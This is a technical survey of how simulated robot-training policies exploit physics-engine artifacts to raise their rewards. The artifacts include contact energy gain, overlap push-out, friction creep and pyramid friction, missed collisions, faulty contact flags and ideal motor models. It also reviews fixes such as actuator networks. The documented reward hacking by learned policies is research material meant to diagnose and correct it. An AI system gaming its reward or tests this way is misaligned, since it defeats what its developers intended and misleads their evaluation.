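In a simulation with a 5-millisecond time step, a 1 kg foot that hits a spring-like ground at 1 m/s sinks 5 mm before any force acts on it. At that depth the spring holds 1.25 joules, though the foot arrived with only 0.5. The simulator then applies 500 newtons for a full 5 milliseconds, which changes the foot's velocity by 2.5 m/s, so it leaves at 1.5 m/s with 2.25 times the energy it arrived with. An exact spring would have stopped the foot at a depth of 3.2 mm and returned it at 1 m/s. With a 1-millisecond step, the simulator applies the force in nine smaller impulses, and the foot leaves at about 1.005 m/s.

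The energy gain also depends on timing. If the foot is 3 mm deep when the simulator first checks for contact after landing, it leaves at only 0.75 m/s and has lost energy. The average gain over all possible timings is about 23%, while the best timing gives 125%. A policy cannot read the simulator's clock, but it issues commands a fixed number of time steps apart, so training can settle on a rhythm in which the feet keep landing at favourable moments.

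This fault increases the reward for speed or foot airtime. The torque penalty does not offset the increase, because the extra energy comes from the simulated floor rather than the motors.

Modern solvers limit this fault, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism, not what MuJoCo or PhysX would do with the same foot. These solvers account for the applied forces when they compute the contact force. A plain spring ignores those forces, which leaves the simulator "perpetually in error-correction mode", in the words of MuJoCo's documentation. To prevent this kind of rebound, MuJoCo's newest integrator (the part that advances the motion from one step to the next) by default replaces a contact spring that is too stiff for the time step with the stiffest one that will not bounce.

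### Deep overlap and the push-out

Bodies still overlap in modern engines, for example when a foot strikes very fast, the motors force two links together, or an episode starts with the robot partly inside the terrain. In the forum thread *Isaacgym collision model penetration*, a user reports that a legged robot sank into flat ground when its ankle could rotate but not when the ankle was fixed. The user could not find the cause.

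To remove an overlap, PhysX adds a correction to the velocity, which *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5* gives as

push-out velocity = β × depth / time step.

The factor β is 0.8 in PhysX 4, while PhysX 5 adjusts it during the simulation. With β at 0.8 and a 5-millisecond time step, a foot that has sunk 10 mm into the floor gets a push-out velocity of 1.6 m/s. An object that kept this velocity after leaving the floor would rise 13 cm. Halving the time step doubles the push-out velocity for the same depth, although shorter steps also make deep overlaps rarer.

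PhysX lets users cap this velocity. Unity, a game engine built on PhysX, documents the setting in *Rigidbody.maxDepenetrationVelocity* as a body's maximum velocity when moving out of a penetrating state. A cap of 1 m/s would cut the 13 cm rise to 5 cm. It would not affect overlaps shallower than 6.25 mm, which already push bodies apart at less than 1 m/s. Unity warns that bodies may fail to separate if the cap is near zero. Very high values can make the simulation unstable.

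A cap limits the speed, but the body may still keep it afterward. Rapier, a different engine, runs further iterations without the push-out forces after its main solve, so that the energy they added does not stay in the simulation (Rapier, *integration parameters*).

A policy can increase its reward by stamping hard or wedging one link against another, so that the simulator launches the robot when it pushes the overlapping bodies apart. Forward speed rises if the push has a forward component, and airtime rises because the foot stays up longer. Penalties on vertical speed and body rotation count against this motion, but the torque penalty covers only the torque used to create the overlap.

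### The slow creep of a loaded foot

In a soft-constraint engine a loaded foot can creep even when the sideways force is well below the friction limit. MuJoCo's reference acceleration has no position term in the friction directions (this applies to its round friction cones), so it reduces to −b × v. The spring that holds the foot up has no sideways counterpart to bring it back to where it landed. Under a steady load the foot settles at a constant speed, with an acceleration of zero, and the relation a = a_ref − R × f gives

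creep speed = R × f / b,

where f is now the friction force. Take a foot with an effective mass of 1 kg, an impedance of 0.9 and a damping b of 100 per second. R is then about 0.11 per kilogram, and a friction force of 10 newtons lets the foot slide at 11 mm/s. A real foot within its friction limit would stay put.

Le Lidec and colleagues saw the effect when they simulated Solo-12, a small quadruped, standing while a horizontal force pushed it. Softening the contacts sideways removed dry friction, and the feet oscillated when they should have been still. They criticize MuJoCo for choosing this softness to make the calculation easier, without physical justification. MuJoCo's documentation describes the slip as "inherent to soft-constraint models" and offers an optional correction called NoSlip, which solves the friction forces a second time with the softening term R set to zero. This correction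 can occasionally destabilize models with many interacting contacts.

When a robot walks at a steady speed on level ground, the horizontal forces on its feet cancel out. If the feet are equally soft, their creep cancels too, so it adds no net travel. Creep can still let the robot change the spacing of its feet without lifting them. Suppose the policy commands joint angles that would put the feet further apart. On a real floor, friction holds the feet in place and the motors keep pushing towards the commanded angles. In the simulator, the feet drift outward until the joints reach those angles, which reduces the torques and the penalty on them. The robot also avoids the tilt and joint acceleration of taking a step. A slip penalty would count against the drift, but at 11 mm/s a squared-speed term is only about 0.0001 before weighting.

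### Friction that depends on direction

Some engines replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, because flat sides give simpler equations. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction along each of two perpendicular axes can separately reach μfₙ. With a μ of 0.5 and a normal force of 100 newtons, a foot can get up to 50 newtons of friction along either axis. On the diagonal, it can get 50 newtons along both axes at once, which combine to 71 newtons.

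A policy can use the extra 41% of friction by pushing diagonally to the pyramid's axes. The robot can then accelerate harder before it slips, which raises the speed or turning term of its reward. On a real floor with the same μ, a diagonal push of 60 newtons makes the foot slide.

The pyramid also misdirects the friction on a foot that is already sliding. The force that removes the most energy lies at a corner of the pyramid, so friction no longer points straight against the motion. If a foot slides forward and drifts slightly to the left, friction pushes it to the right as hard as it pushes it backwards. In Le Lidec and colleagues' test, a cube launched along one axis veered off its straight path.

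MuJoCo's pyramid lies inside the cone, so it gives too little friction rather than too much. The foot still gets 50 newtons along the axes but only 35 on the diagonal. A policy gains no extra grip from this, though training may favour gaits aligned with the axes for no physical reason. Adding sides to the pyramid brings it closer to the cone when contacts are hard. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the two never match exactly for soft contacts, and in earlier versions this difference made fine grasping difficult with the pyramid. Users can choose the round cone instead.

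### Missed collisions

A foot swinging at 5 m/s moves 25 mm in a 5-millisecond simulation step. It can pass through a 20 mm board between two collision checks, and the engine then computes no contact force.

To prevent this, PhysX creates a contact as soon as two shapes come within a distance called the contact offset, so the solver can slow a body before it reaches the surface. In *İsaac Gym Wheel Rover Physics Problem*, a user had set this offset to 0.00001 m with a time step of 1/120 s. A body moving at 1 m/s covers 8.3 mm in one step, about 800 times the offset. The advice in the thread was to keep the offset above 5 mm, ideally at 1 to 2 cm.

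The engine may also leave out some collisions on purpose. By default, MuJoCo skips contacts between a body and its parent body, because neighbouring links often overlap slightly at the joint. A simulated shin can then pass into the thigh unless a joint limit stops it.

A leg that passes through a step edge or another leg takes a more direct path, which raises the speed term of the reward. The collision penalty stays at zero because the engine recorded no collision. That penalty has a weight of −0.02 in the Go1 reward, but even a weight of −20 would make no difference here. Fast swings also help the policy because they make the engine more likely to miss a collision.

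### Solvers that stop early

Most contact solvers improve a guess step by step. Projected Gauss-Seidel, a very common one, updates the force at one contact at a time while holding the others fixed, then repeats the process. Isaac Lab offers both this solver and a variant, Temporal Gauss-Seidel, which its *PhysX Configuration* lists as the default and recommends for jointed robots. Engineers limit the number of iterations to save time, and the engine uses whatever forces it has when the solver stops.

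Le Lidec and colleagues tested a deliberately hard case, a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a 1 g cube. The solvers that handle one contact at a time failed to converge within the 10,000 iterations allowed, and the motion became unrealistic. Accuracy improved as the two masses became more similar. MuJoCo's developers report that 10 passes of Gauss-Seidel are enough in practice for typical robot models. These findings can both be right, because MuJoCo softens the contacts, which makes the problem easier to solve.

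The number of iterations can also change without anyone editing the robot. In PhysX, each object has its own iteration setting, and every group of interacting objects uses the highest setting in the group. According to NVIDIA, the whole scene counts as one group when the simulation runs on a graphics processor. An object elsewhere in the scene can therefore make the robot's contacts more accurate, and that accuracy can be lost when the object is removed.

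It is harder to predict how a policy will benefit from early solver stopping than from the other artifacts. Leftover error may let a foot slide when friction should hold it, or let a heavy trunk press a light foot into the floor until the push-out acts. This error is likely in postures with many contacts, such as kneeling on the shins as well as the feet, because the contact forces depend more on each other. The policy may earn a higher speed reward, or a smaller torque penalty if the false force carries some of the load. MuJoCo has an optional check for this error that recomputes the forces from the finished motion with a separate formula. A mismatch means that the solver is not converging well.

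### How much the contact model matters for walking

Le Lidec and colleagues also had the simulated Solo-12 walk under several contact models, using a controller that repeatedly replans its motion. The choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed on flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but the speeds soon diverged on bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3. The feet mostly stuck in the first test but often slid in the second, and the models differ most during sliding.

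The test involved no policy training or hardware, so it does not measure exploitation. A controller that replans from the current state also corrects for some of the error, and no part of the test searched for motions that exploit a physics fault. Training on the high-friction flat ground could still find the sliding gaits for which the models give different results.

### Changes to the engines in 2026

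Google DeepMind and NVIDIA jointly develop MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA's graphics processors that was officially released in February 2026 (MuJoCo *Changelog*, 2026). According to *MuJoCo 3.5*, it is a main part of Newton, an open-source simulator that can run several engines and that the Linux Foundation hosts. Newton translates its contact settings for MuJoCo, and its *MuJoCo Integration* notes that hollow meshes become convex hulls in the process, which changes where collisions happen. The Genesis simulator also follows MuJoCo's soft-contact convention, according to its *Rigid constraint model*. An engineer who moves from PhysX to one of these simulators removes some artifacts but introduces others, including creep.

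Some of MuJoCo's changes in 2026 removed faults. Since April, MuJoCo has returned several contact points by default when two flat convex surfaces meet. With only one point, a flat foot on a box-shaped step can rock about it. Since May, users can have MuJoCo compute the softness R from the robot's current pose. By default, it estimates R once from the initial pose, which in severe cases can make contacts far too hard and the simulation unstable.

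Updates can also introduce artifacts. In April, MuJoCo 3.7.0 changed how the simulator computes the rotation of free bodies, such as a ball or a loose tool. The new method conserved energy when nothing touched the body but added energy when something did, which MuJoCo's developers acknowledged 27 days later. Version 3.8.1 restricted the method, and version 3.11.0 replaced it in July. Sims's swimmers exploited an integration error of the same general kind more than 30 years ago.

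In May MuJoCo also changed the meaning of two contact settings, the margin and the gap. Before the change, contact forces acted on a shape with both set to 0.1 only once it touched something. The same file now produces forces 10 cm away from the surface unless the user converts it. Most models have a gap of zero and behave as before.

### Rewards that read the contacts

In all these cases the artifact changes the motion, and the reward then measures that motion correctly. But some reward terms use the contact results directly. The foot-airtime term depends on when a foot lands, and a slip penalty depends on whether a moving foot is on the ground. Both usually rely on a contact flag, which the training code switches on when the simulated force exceeds a threshold.

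Simulated contact readings can be wrong even when the robot's motion is right. A comment in legged_gym, a widely used training code for legged robots in Isaac Gym, warns that the PhysX physics engine reports contacts unreliably on meshes, which the code uses for rough terrain. In *Noisy net contact force on uneven mesh terrain*, a user placed a cube on such a mesh and found noisy contact forces whether the simulation ran on the CPU or the GPU. The user suspected that the noise was related to a problem with triangle meshes described in Isaac Gym's documentation.

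The legged_gym code works around the problem by counting a foot as down if the upward force exceeds 1 newton at the current or previous check. This handles a single missed reading. If the force is missing at two checks in a row, the code starts timing a swing even though the foot never left the ground.

For each landing, the airtime term adds the length of the swing minus 0.5 seconds, which rewards long steps and penalizes short ones. Two swings of 0.3 seconds with a brief touch between them score −0.2 each, or −0.4 in total before weighting. If the simulator misses the touch, they count as one 0.6-second swing and score +0.1. Training then favours light, short touches that the simulator misses. The opposite error, a false contact halfway through a 0.6-second swing, penalizes good walking by changing the score from +0.1 to −0.4.

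Timing can hide contacts too. If the physics advances in 5-millisecond steps and the training code reads the forces once per 20-millisecond command, the code misses three of every four steps. A reply in *Missing Contact because of bouncing* attributes a user's missing contacts to a check that did not line up with the sensor's updates or with the short duration of fast impacts. The reply includes a note that it is still under review.

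A false force reading can even end an episode. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, which defines a walking task for a quadruped, treats the robot as fallen when the collision force on its trunk exceeds 1. A spurious force above that threshold ends a good episode early. If the simulator misses a real contact, the robot can keep collecting reward while lying on the ground.

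Solvers that work one contact at a time can return sideways forces at the feet that oppose each other and cancel, leaving the robot's motion unchanged. A penalty on the size of the contact force still counts these forces, even though a real sensor might never measure them, and a policy may learn a different stance only to reduce them.

A slip penalty multiplies the foot's sideways speed by the contact flag. If the flag is zero below a threshold of 1 newton, a foot that slides while pressing down with 0.9 newtons gets no penalty. An engineer who sees feet sliding in the video will probably raise the slip weight, but that has no effect on this slide because the flag is still zero.

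## Walking robots that vibrate, slip or over-drive their motors

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, only for matching commanded speeds. The robot matched them almost perfectly by vibrating its legs against the ground, without taking a proper step.

### Three rewards for the same robot

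The study compared that task-only reward with two others. One added 13 style terms with hand-set weights, mostly penalties on things like torque, joint acceleration, changes in the commands and large contact forces. The other replaced those 13 terms with a single style score, which a neural network learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning.

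The network, a discriminator, looks at how a body moves from one instant to the next and outputs a number D. Training pushes D towards 1 for the dog's movements and towards −1 for the robot's. The style score is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²),

which is 1 if the network takes the robot for the dog and 0 if it recognizes the robot. The total reward is 0.35 times the task terms plus 0.65 times the style score. Nobody has to write a penalty for vibration, because the dog doesn't vibrate.

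Escontrela and colleagues then measured each policy's average speed in simulation and its cost of transport, which is the motors' mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Commanded speed | Task terms only | With 13 hand-set style terms | With style learned from a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42 m/s, cost 14.03 | 0.41 m/s, cost 1.54 | 0.36 m/s, cost 1.07 |
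| 0.8 m/s | 0.82 m/s, cost 8.00 | 0.88 m/s, cost 1.37 | 0.77 m/s, cost 0.93 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.22 m/s, cost 6.05 | 1.28 m/s, cost 1.40 | 1.11 m/s, cost 1.02 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61 m/s, cost 5.18 | 1.67 m/s, cost 1.41 | 1.52 m/s, cost 1.12 |

The vibrating policy was the most accurate of the three at every speed except the slowest, so an engineer who chose a policy by how well it tracked speed in simulation would probably have kept it. It used 3.7 to 9 times as much energy per metre as the policy with hand-set terms.

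Multiplying the cost of transport by speed gives the power used per newton of robot weight. For the vibrating policy, this rises from about 5.9 watts at the slowest command to 8.3 at the fastest, an increase of only 42% for nearly four times the speed. With the hand-set terms, it rises from 0.63 to 2.35 watts, roughly in proportion to speed. Most of the vibrating policy's power therefore seems to go into shaking at every speed.

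Escontrela and colleagues say that the policy without the learned style exploits inaccurate simulator dynamics, with high motor speeds, large torques and high-impulse contacts with the ground. They judged its motion "too violent to deploy" and tested it only in simulation. The policy with the learned style ran on the real A1.

The comparison shows that the reward determined whether the robot vibrated, but not which part of the simulated physics made vibration work, because nobody ran the same policy with a different contact solver or motor model. Either could be responsible, since the push-out forces and missed contacts described in the previous section can reward fast, hard footfalls, and so can simulated motors that reverse faster than real ones. The random variation the study describes for training covered friction, body mass, motor gains and sudden pushes, but not motor delay. The study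 documents an exploit in simulation but does not establish what the real A1 would have done. It might have crept forward, shaken on the spot or broken a gearbox.

### Stutter steps

Some fast, nervous stepping carries over to hardware. In his webinar, Morgenstein showed a real humanoid crossing a parkour course with many small stutter steps, a problem he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". He links it to the reward, because falling ends the episode and usually carries the largest penalty. The robot therefore learns to put staying upright first and keeps taking small steps to reorient itself.

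*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes another source, the random commands at the start of training. In a light robot, these commands make the legs stutter at high frequency. The stutter soon turns into rapid footsteps, which keep the robot upright and let it start learning to walk. The policy may keep some of this high-frequency motion unless a penalty removes it.

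Random joint commands during training help larger humanoids less. According to Morgenstein and colleagues, the joint stiffness needed to hold a robot up against gravity grows with the fourth power of its size, while its motors' torque grows with the third. A humanoid twice as large needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so a random command half as big drives its motors to their limit. Training then mostly explores full torque in one direction or the other. Engineers can lower the simulated stiffness to make learning easier, but the policy transfers badly if the real joints are stiffer.

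Neither explanation depends on a physics error, and the stutter steps also happened on a real floor, where no simulator artifact could sustain them. But both explanations come from practitioners and have not been tested. A test would train several humanoids that differ only in the fall penalty, or only in the size of the random commands, and compare their steps.

### Hard landings and dragging feet

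Simulated feet don't wear out or make noise when they land, so training doesn't favor a policy that puts its feet down gently unless the reward includes a term for it.

*Olaf* (2025) trains a walking robot modelled on an animated character with an added reward for reducing foot impacts. In a five-minute comparison on hardware, the mean sound level was 13.5 decibels lower than the baseline, about a 22-fold drop in sound power. Without the added term, the feet reached higher peak speeds at impact. The baseline reward therefore caused the loud footsteps. The robot could walk either way, so hard landings alone are not evidence that a policy exploits the simulator.

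The floor also affects walking noise. In *QuietWalk* (2026), researchers recorded a humanoid walking on several surfaces and in several kinds of footwear, using a policy trained for quiet walking. The noise differed by nearly 20 decibels between high-heeled shoes on wood and sneakers on a yoga mat. That gap is larger than the one the *Olaf* reward produced, although the robots and recordings differ. A simulator that gives every floor the same stiffness cannot predict this gap.

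Simulated and real impacts are also hard to compare directly. *TactileStep* (2026) measured landings of a Unitree G1 humanoid in both settings. The simulation measurement was the largest normal force within a landing window, while the hardware measurement was the first rise in the force curve after touchdown. These are different quantities, so a gap between them need not come from a simulator error. The paper also recorded footstep noise, with a noise floor of 55 to 60 decibels from the robot's own fan.

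The foot-dragging gait of Ma and colleagues' Go1 failed on hardware, but as with the A1, nobody isolated which part of the physics was responsible.

### Motors that respond at once

Motors are easier to isolate than contact, because an engineer can test one on a bench or replay recorded commands in a simulator. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, explain that simulators usually treat a joint as a nearly ideal source of torque. The simulator calculates the torque commanded by the low-level controller and applies it immediately. A real motor responds late, smooths out fast changes and can produce less torque as it speeds up.

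A delay can turn a motor that calms a shaking joint into one that shakes it harder. The simulated Go1's controller, for example, has a stiffness of 20 and a damping of 0.5, and the damping takes energy out of any oscillation. If the torque arrives T seconds late while the joint swings around a fixed target at ω radians per second, the effective damping becomes

0.5 × cos(ωT) − (20/ω) × sin(ωT).

Without a delay, the damping is 0.5 at every frequency. With a hypothetical delay of 20 milliseconds, it falls to about 0.07 when the joint swings three times a second and to zero at six swings a second. At ten swings a second it is −0.15, so the motor adds energy to the swing. The torque meant to pull the joint back arrives when the joint is already moving back, so it pushes the joint further in that direction.

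Ideal simulated motors follow commands exactly, so a policy can correct every small tilt by sharply reversing its command. This raises the speed and posture reward terms, and the torque and action-rate penalties may be too small to discourage it. A real motor responds late and more weakly, possibly when the policy is already commanding the opposite motion, so the same corrections that steadied the simulated robot can make the real one shake.

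If the simulated knee keeps its full torque at any speed, the robot can swing its leg forward faster in simulation than the real motor allows. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a common remedy for the Booster T1 humanoid. Its developers measured how each motor's torque falls with speed and set the simulated torque and speed limits at the bend in the curve. For the knee, these limits were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second.

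Isaac Lab and mjlab, a more recent training tool, include motor limits of this general kind, according to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026). Simulating a completely ideal motor is therefore often a choice today. The paper argues that simplified limits work at low to moderate speeds but become inaccurate in sustained fast running, when electrical effects inside the motor leave less voltage for producing torque. A reward for top speed pushes the policy towards this kind of running.

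### The first actuator network

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a quadruped whose ability to walk at all depended on the motor model. Its motors drive the joints through springs, which protect the robot from impacts but make the motors' response hard to write down in equations. An earlier hand-built model had nearly a hundred parameters.

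Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, an actuator network, to predict the torque at a joint. They collected the data as follows:

1. The robot moved its feet up and down in waves of 5 to 10 centimetres, at 1 to 25 cycles a second, while people pushed it about.
2. The robot recorded position errors, joint speeds and measured torques 400 times a second. Since it has twelve identical motors, less than four minutes gave over a million samples.
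3. The network learned to predict the torque from the position error and speed at the current instant and at 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. This short history lets it infer delays that a single reading would not reveal.

On new data from the trained walking policies, the network's average torque error was 0.966 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for an ideal motor model. The robot's maximum torque is 40 newton-metres.

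Hwangbo and colleagues then used the same method to train walking policies with three motor models: the network, the ideal motor, and an analytical model they had tuned for more than a week. On the robot, the policies trained with the ideal and analytical models shook the limbs violently and could not take one step without falling. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without a failure. A separate high-speed policy reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot.

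This is strong evidence that the motor model caused the failure, because the training procedure stayed the same. The evidence about delay is weaker. Hwangbo and colleagues say the shaking was "probably" due to delays that the models handled badly, but they did not add a delay to the ideal motor and try again. Their analytical model included delays and still failed.

A learned motor model can also have artifacts. When the training data covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the network produced unnatural oscillations even in simulation. A policy could exploit these oscillations as readily as a fault in the contact solver.

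### The Unsupervised Actuator Net

ANYmal can measure the torque at its joints, but many robots cannot. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) wanted a 60 kg Unitree B2 quadruped with an arm on its back to throw, lift and drag objects. The arm uses harmonic drives, which are compact gears with a flexible toothed ring. Their friction and lag make it hard to estimate torque accurately from motor current.

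They rewarded the robot for a plain goal, such as throwing the ball as far as possible, because a reward for copying a reference motion would limit its performance. They warn that plain-goal rewards are prone to "reward hacking", by which they mean physics exploits.

The Unsupervised Actuator Net, or UAN, corrects the simulated motor without torque measurements. Fey and colleagues recorded the real arm while sending it square waves, sine waves and random torques. They then put a simulated arm in a recorded state, replayed the recorded torques and let the network add a correction to each one. Because the right corrections weren't known in advance, they trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the simulated joints stayed to the recorded positions. The network's input is only the last 100 milliseconds of position and speed errors at one joint, which limits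 how much it can memorize about a particular motion.

To test it, Fey and colleagues trained throwing policies with six motor models and ran each on the real arm, bolted to a fixed base so that the quadruped could not fall over. The policy from the unmodified simulator strayed widely and failed to throw the ball. Policies trained with randomly varied motor parameters were also unstable, with or without a method that estimates the parameters while the robot runs. Policies trained with two other models, a network based on motor current and a fitted set of friction and inertia values, threw promisingly in simulation but transferred less well to hardware. The UAN policy threw farthest on hardware and had the smallest gap between simulated and real distance.

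They ran the other tasks on the whole robot, and only with the UAN:

| Task | In simulation | On hardware with the UAN | Comparison without the UAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a 100 g ball | Slightly less than on hardware | About 20 m | Fixed-base arm only |
| Lifting a weight | Consistently up to 8 kg | 5 lb and 10 lb dumbbells (2.3 and 4.5 kg), held for over 5 seconds | None |
| Dragging a load | Up to 150 kg | 10 m against 113 N of friction, but about 0.5 m against 230 N | None |

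The throwing test ties the failure to the arm's motors because the models differed only there. The lifting and dragging results show that the whole method works, but not how much the UAN contributes. The leg motors had no such network and relied instead on random variation and a torque limit that fell with speed. Fey and colleagues suspect that the real throw went farther than the simulated one because the simulated contact between the ball and its bucket was inaccurate.

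Motor models also don't cover the strength of the arm's links. During development, two links on the real arm failed under the loads of these motions, and the team had to reinforce the arm. Simulated links don't bend or break, so a reward for distance doesn't penalize motions that would overload real ones.

### A motor error that only one reward exploits

A bad motor model can make a robot perform poorly even if its policy doesn't exploit the model's errors. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, every policy will fall short. Changing the reward while keeping the simulator's error fixed helps to show exploitation.

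Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Contact-UAN* with a jumping Unitree G1. They first rewarded the robot for copying a reference jump, then continued training with a reward for height. They ran both stages with and without a UAN they had trained on 6.5 minutes of real walking.

| Motor model | Reward for copying a reference jump | Further training for height |
|---|---|---|
| Standard simulator | Works on hardware | Fails during landing |
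| With the UAN | Works, with better tracking and a higher jump | Works, with a still higher jump and stable landings |

The standard motor model was accurate enough while the reward kept the robot near the reference. Once the robot was rewarded for height, training moved the policy to motions that the model did not simulate accurately enough. Fey and colleagues say only that the failure is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the motor model. They applied additional random variation of the robot's properties only to the policies without the UAN, which complicates the comparison. Such variation usually helps a policy transfer to hardware, but it can also change what the policy learns.

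In the same study's running tests, the policy without the UAN drove the motors too hard. At commands of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 m/s, both policies reached similar speeds, but the one with the UAN used 20% less torque. At 3.0 m/s, the policy without it triggered the motors' overheating protection after a few seconds, while the UAN policy averaged 3.13 m/s. Heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, so 20% less torque means about 36% less heat. Training can only reduce the torque that the simulator calculates. If that figure is wrong, the torque penalty is too large for some motions and too small for others, whatever its weight.

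Contact errors can also be mistaken for motor errors. To fit the UAN, the team replayed recorded walking in MuJoCo, where contacts are soft. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres roughly halved the force on its foot. If replays started at the wrong height, the network would learn to correct the motors for an error in the starting position. The team therefore estimated the depth and tilt of the foot from the robot's own sensors. In tests between two simulators, this raised the share of policy runs that survived 20 seconds from 49.8% to 96.7%.

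### Other tests of motors and joints

Kovalev and colleagues made a simpler comparison on a walking robot. They trained two policies with the same reward and training settings, one using default motor values and the other using a motor model fitted to recorded joint motion. Over ten runs each, the policy trained with the fitted model travelled 46% farther on average and turned off course by 75% less. The motor model clearly caused the difference, but the default policy may not have exploited a physics error, since the real motors may simply have been weaker or slower than the simulated ones.

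*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports a similar result for Boston Dynamics' quadruped. With fitted simulator parameters, knee commands and torques on the robot matched the simulation more closely than with the baseline. Both policies still swung their legs too slowly on hardware because the simulator had no parameter for the robot's limits on power distribution, so fitting could not correct this motor-side error.

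The evidence is less clear for heavy hydraulic robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a policy trained without an actuator model could not produce its target torques and lost stability as the commanded speed rose. A policy trained with the model stayed stable. But the failing policy commanded torques and the stable one commanded joint positions, so the actuator model was not the only difference between them.

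Leaving out details of the parts between motor and foot can also cause failures. The small humanoid BRUCE has play in its joints and some give in its linkages. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies trained without simulating these tended to fail on hardware when the robot tipped backwards. BRUCE's heel is short, and the give in the real joints limits how hard it can press there, so a simulated robot with a rigid ankle can recover in a way that the real one can't.

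Simulated tests can also change a robot's joints without changing the ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes such tests for the humanoid TOCABI. The researchers trained policies with domain randomization, then added a joint stiffness that the training simulator could not represent. Policies from two training runs collapsed completely, and one from another run reached 0.00 m/s. The researchers tested soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet separately. A joint error can therefore stop a walking policy even if the contact model is unchanged, although this result comes from simulation alone.

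### A fish that flutters

Simulators can also reward fast, tiny motions in swimming robots. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish in a simulator where the tail leaves no wake, so thrust depends only on the tail's speed at that instant. That speed is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so a 40-degree stroke once a second gives the same thrust as a 10-degree stroke four times a second. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on a small, fast flutter.

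Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because both strokes have the same peak speed. Smoothing the commands made the strokes smaller, and the policy then fluttered even faster. Maloney and colleagues then had the policy choose the settings of a rhythm generator with a fixed maximum frequency, which prevented it from fluttering. They set the maximum to match the frequency range in which they had fitted the simulated water to real swimming.

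Here the water model caused the flutter, as its thrust equation shows. The team tentatively expected the flutter to fail on the real fish, but their main hardware tests used the policy with the generator. That policy worked in an outdoor pool, where the fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of its 22 stationary targets. It worked even though the simulated motor was almost ideal, with no delay and a position gain about 150 times the value the team later measured. The real motor had a delay of about 14 milliseconds. The team concludes that a simulator need only be accurate for the motions its controller can produce.

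## Robot hands and assembly: overlapping objects and excess grip

In simulated assembly, a small overlap between parts can turn a failed attempt into a success. A hole is slightly wider than the peg that fits it, and engineers call the difference the clearance. If the simulator lets the parts overlap by more than the clearance, a peg that would stop at the rim of a real hole can slide into the simulated one.

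A robot hand usually holds an object at a few small contact points, so grasping depends heavily on friction. An error in the simulated friction at one of those points can determine whether the object stays in the hand.

### Clearances smaller than the overlap

In *Factory*, Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) extended PhysX to simulate assembly with realistic parts. One test scene has a 4 mm peg with a clearance of 0.104 mm, which follows an industrial standard. Earlier assembly studies in MuJoCo typically used clearances of 0.5 to 10 mm, which are easier to simulate.

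Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, used Factory to train a robot arm to insert pegs and gears, then tried the peg policy on electrical plugs that were not used in training. The pegs had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The training code discarded an episode if the parts overlapped by more than 1 mm and reduced the reward for shallower overlaps. An episode could therefore still earn reward with an overlap of almost twice the clearance. For Factory's 4 mm peg, 1 mm would be nearly ten times the clearance. Tang and colleagues chose this limit, so it is not a measurement of typical overlap. NVIDIA's *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality* describes small overlaps as unavoidable in most simulators, especially when they run in real time.

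A round peg centred in a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance has 0.25 mm of space on each side. If the peg is 1 mm off centre, it can go in only by overlapping the wall by 0.75 mm. A simulator that allows this overlap gives the policy its success bonus, while a real peg would stop at the rim. Errors of this size are realistic. Tang and colleagues added random errors of up to 2 mm along each horizontal axis to the target position in their insertion trials on the robot. The real robot has to find the hole by touch, and the success bonus does little to teach this to a policy that can push through the simulated wall.

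Factory reduces overlap by describing the parts more precisely. A convex hull would fill in the threads of a nut and bolt, so Narang and colleagues store each part's shape as a fine grid of signed distances, usually with at least 256 cells along each side. The program creates one contact for each triangle on a part's surface. A small nut and bolt produce about 16,000 contacts, which the program reduces to about 300 so that it can simulate 1,000 pairs in real time. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that large flat faces allow penetration, because they may have only a few triangles and therefore few contacts.

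Parts can also overlap because their computer models are wrong. In the public models of one standard set of assembly parts, the network plug and its socket intersected when put together, so no contact solver could insert the plug without an overlap. Narang and colleagues supplied 60 part models with realistic dimensions to replace models like these.

They also trained a policy to screw a nut onto a bolt, and it succeeded in 85.6% of 1,024 simulated episodes. They regard successful training as qualitative evidence that the simulator is robust, because policies tend to find and exploit a simulator's inaccuracies. This is weak evidence on its own, since a policy that exploits an inaccuracy can also have a high success rate.

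Narang and colleagues' comparison of contact forces is more informative. The forces at the simulated fingertips fell in the middle of the range measured when people tightened nuts with a wrench, although the reward did not include force. But the plot omits extreme outliers, which could include brief forces from the simulator pushing overlapping parts apart. The team did not test the policy on a robot, and they say the force comparison does not guarantee that it would transfer to one.

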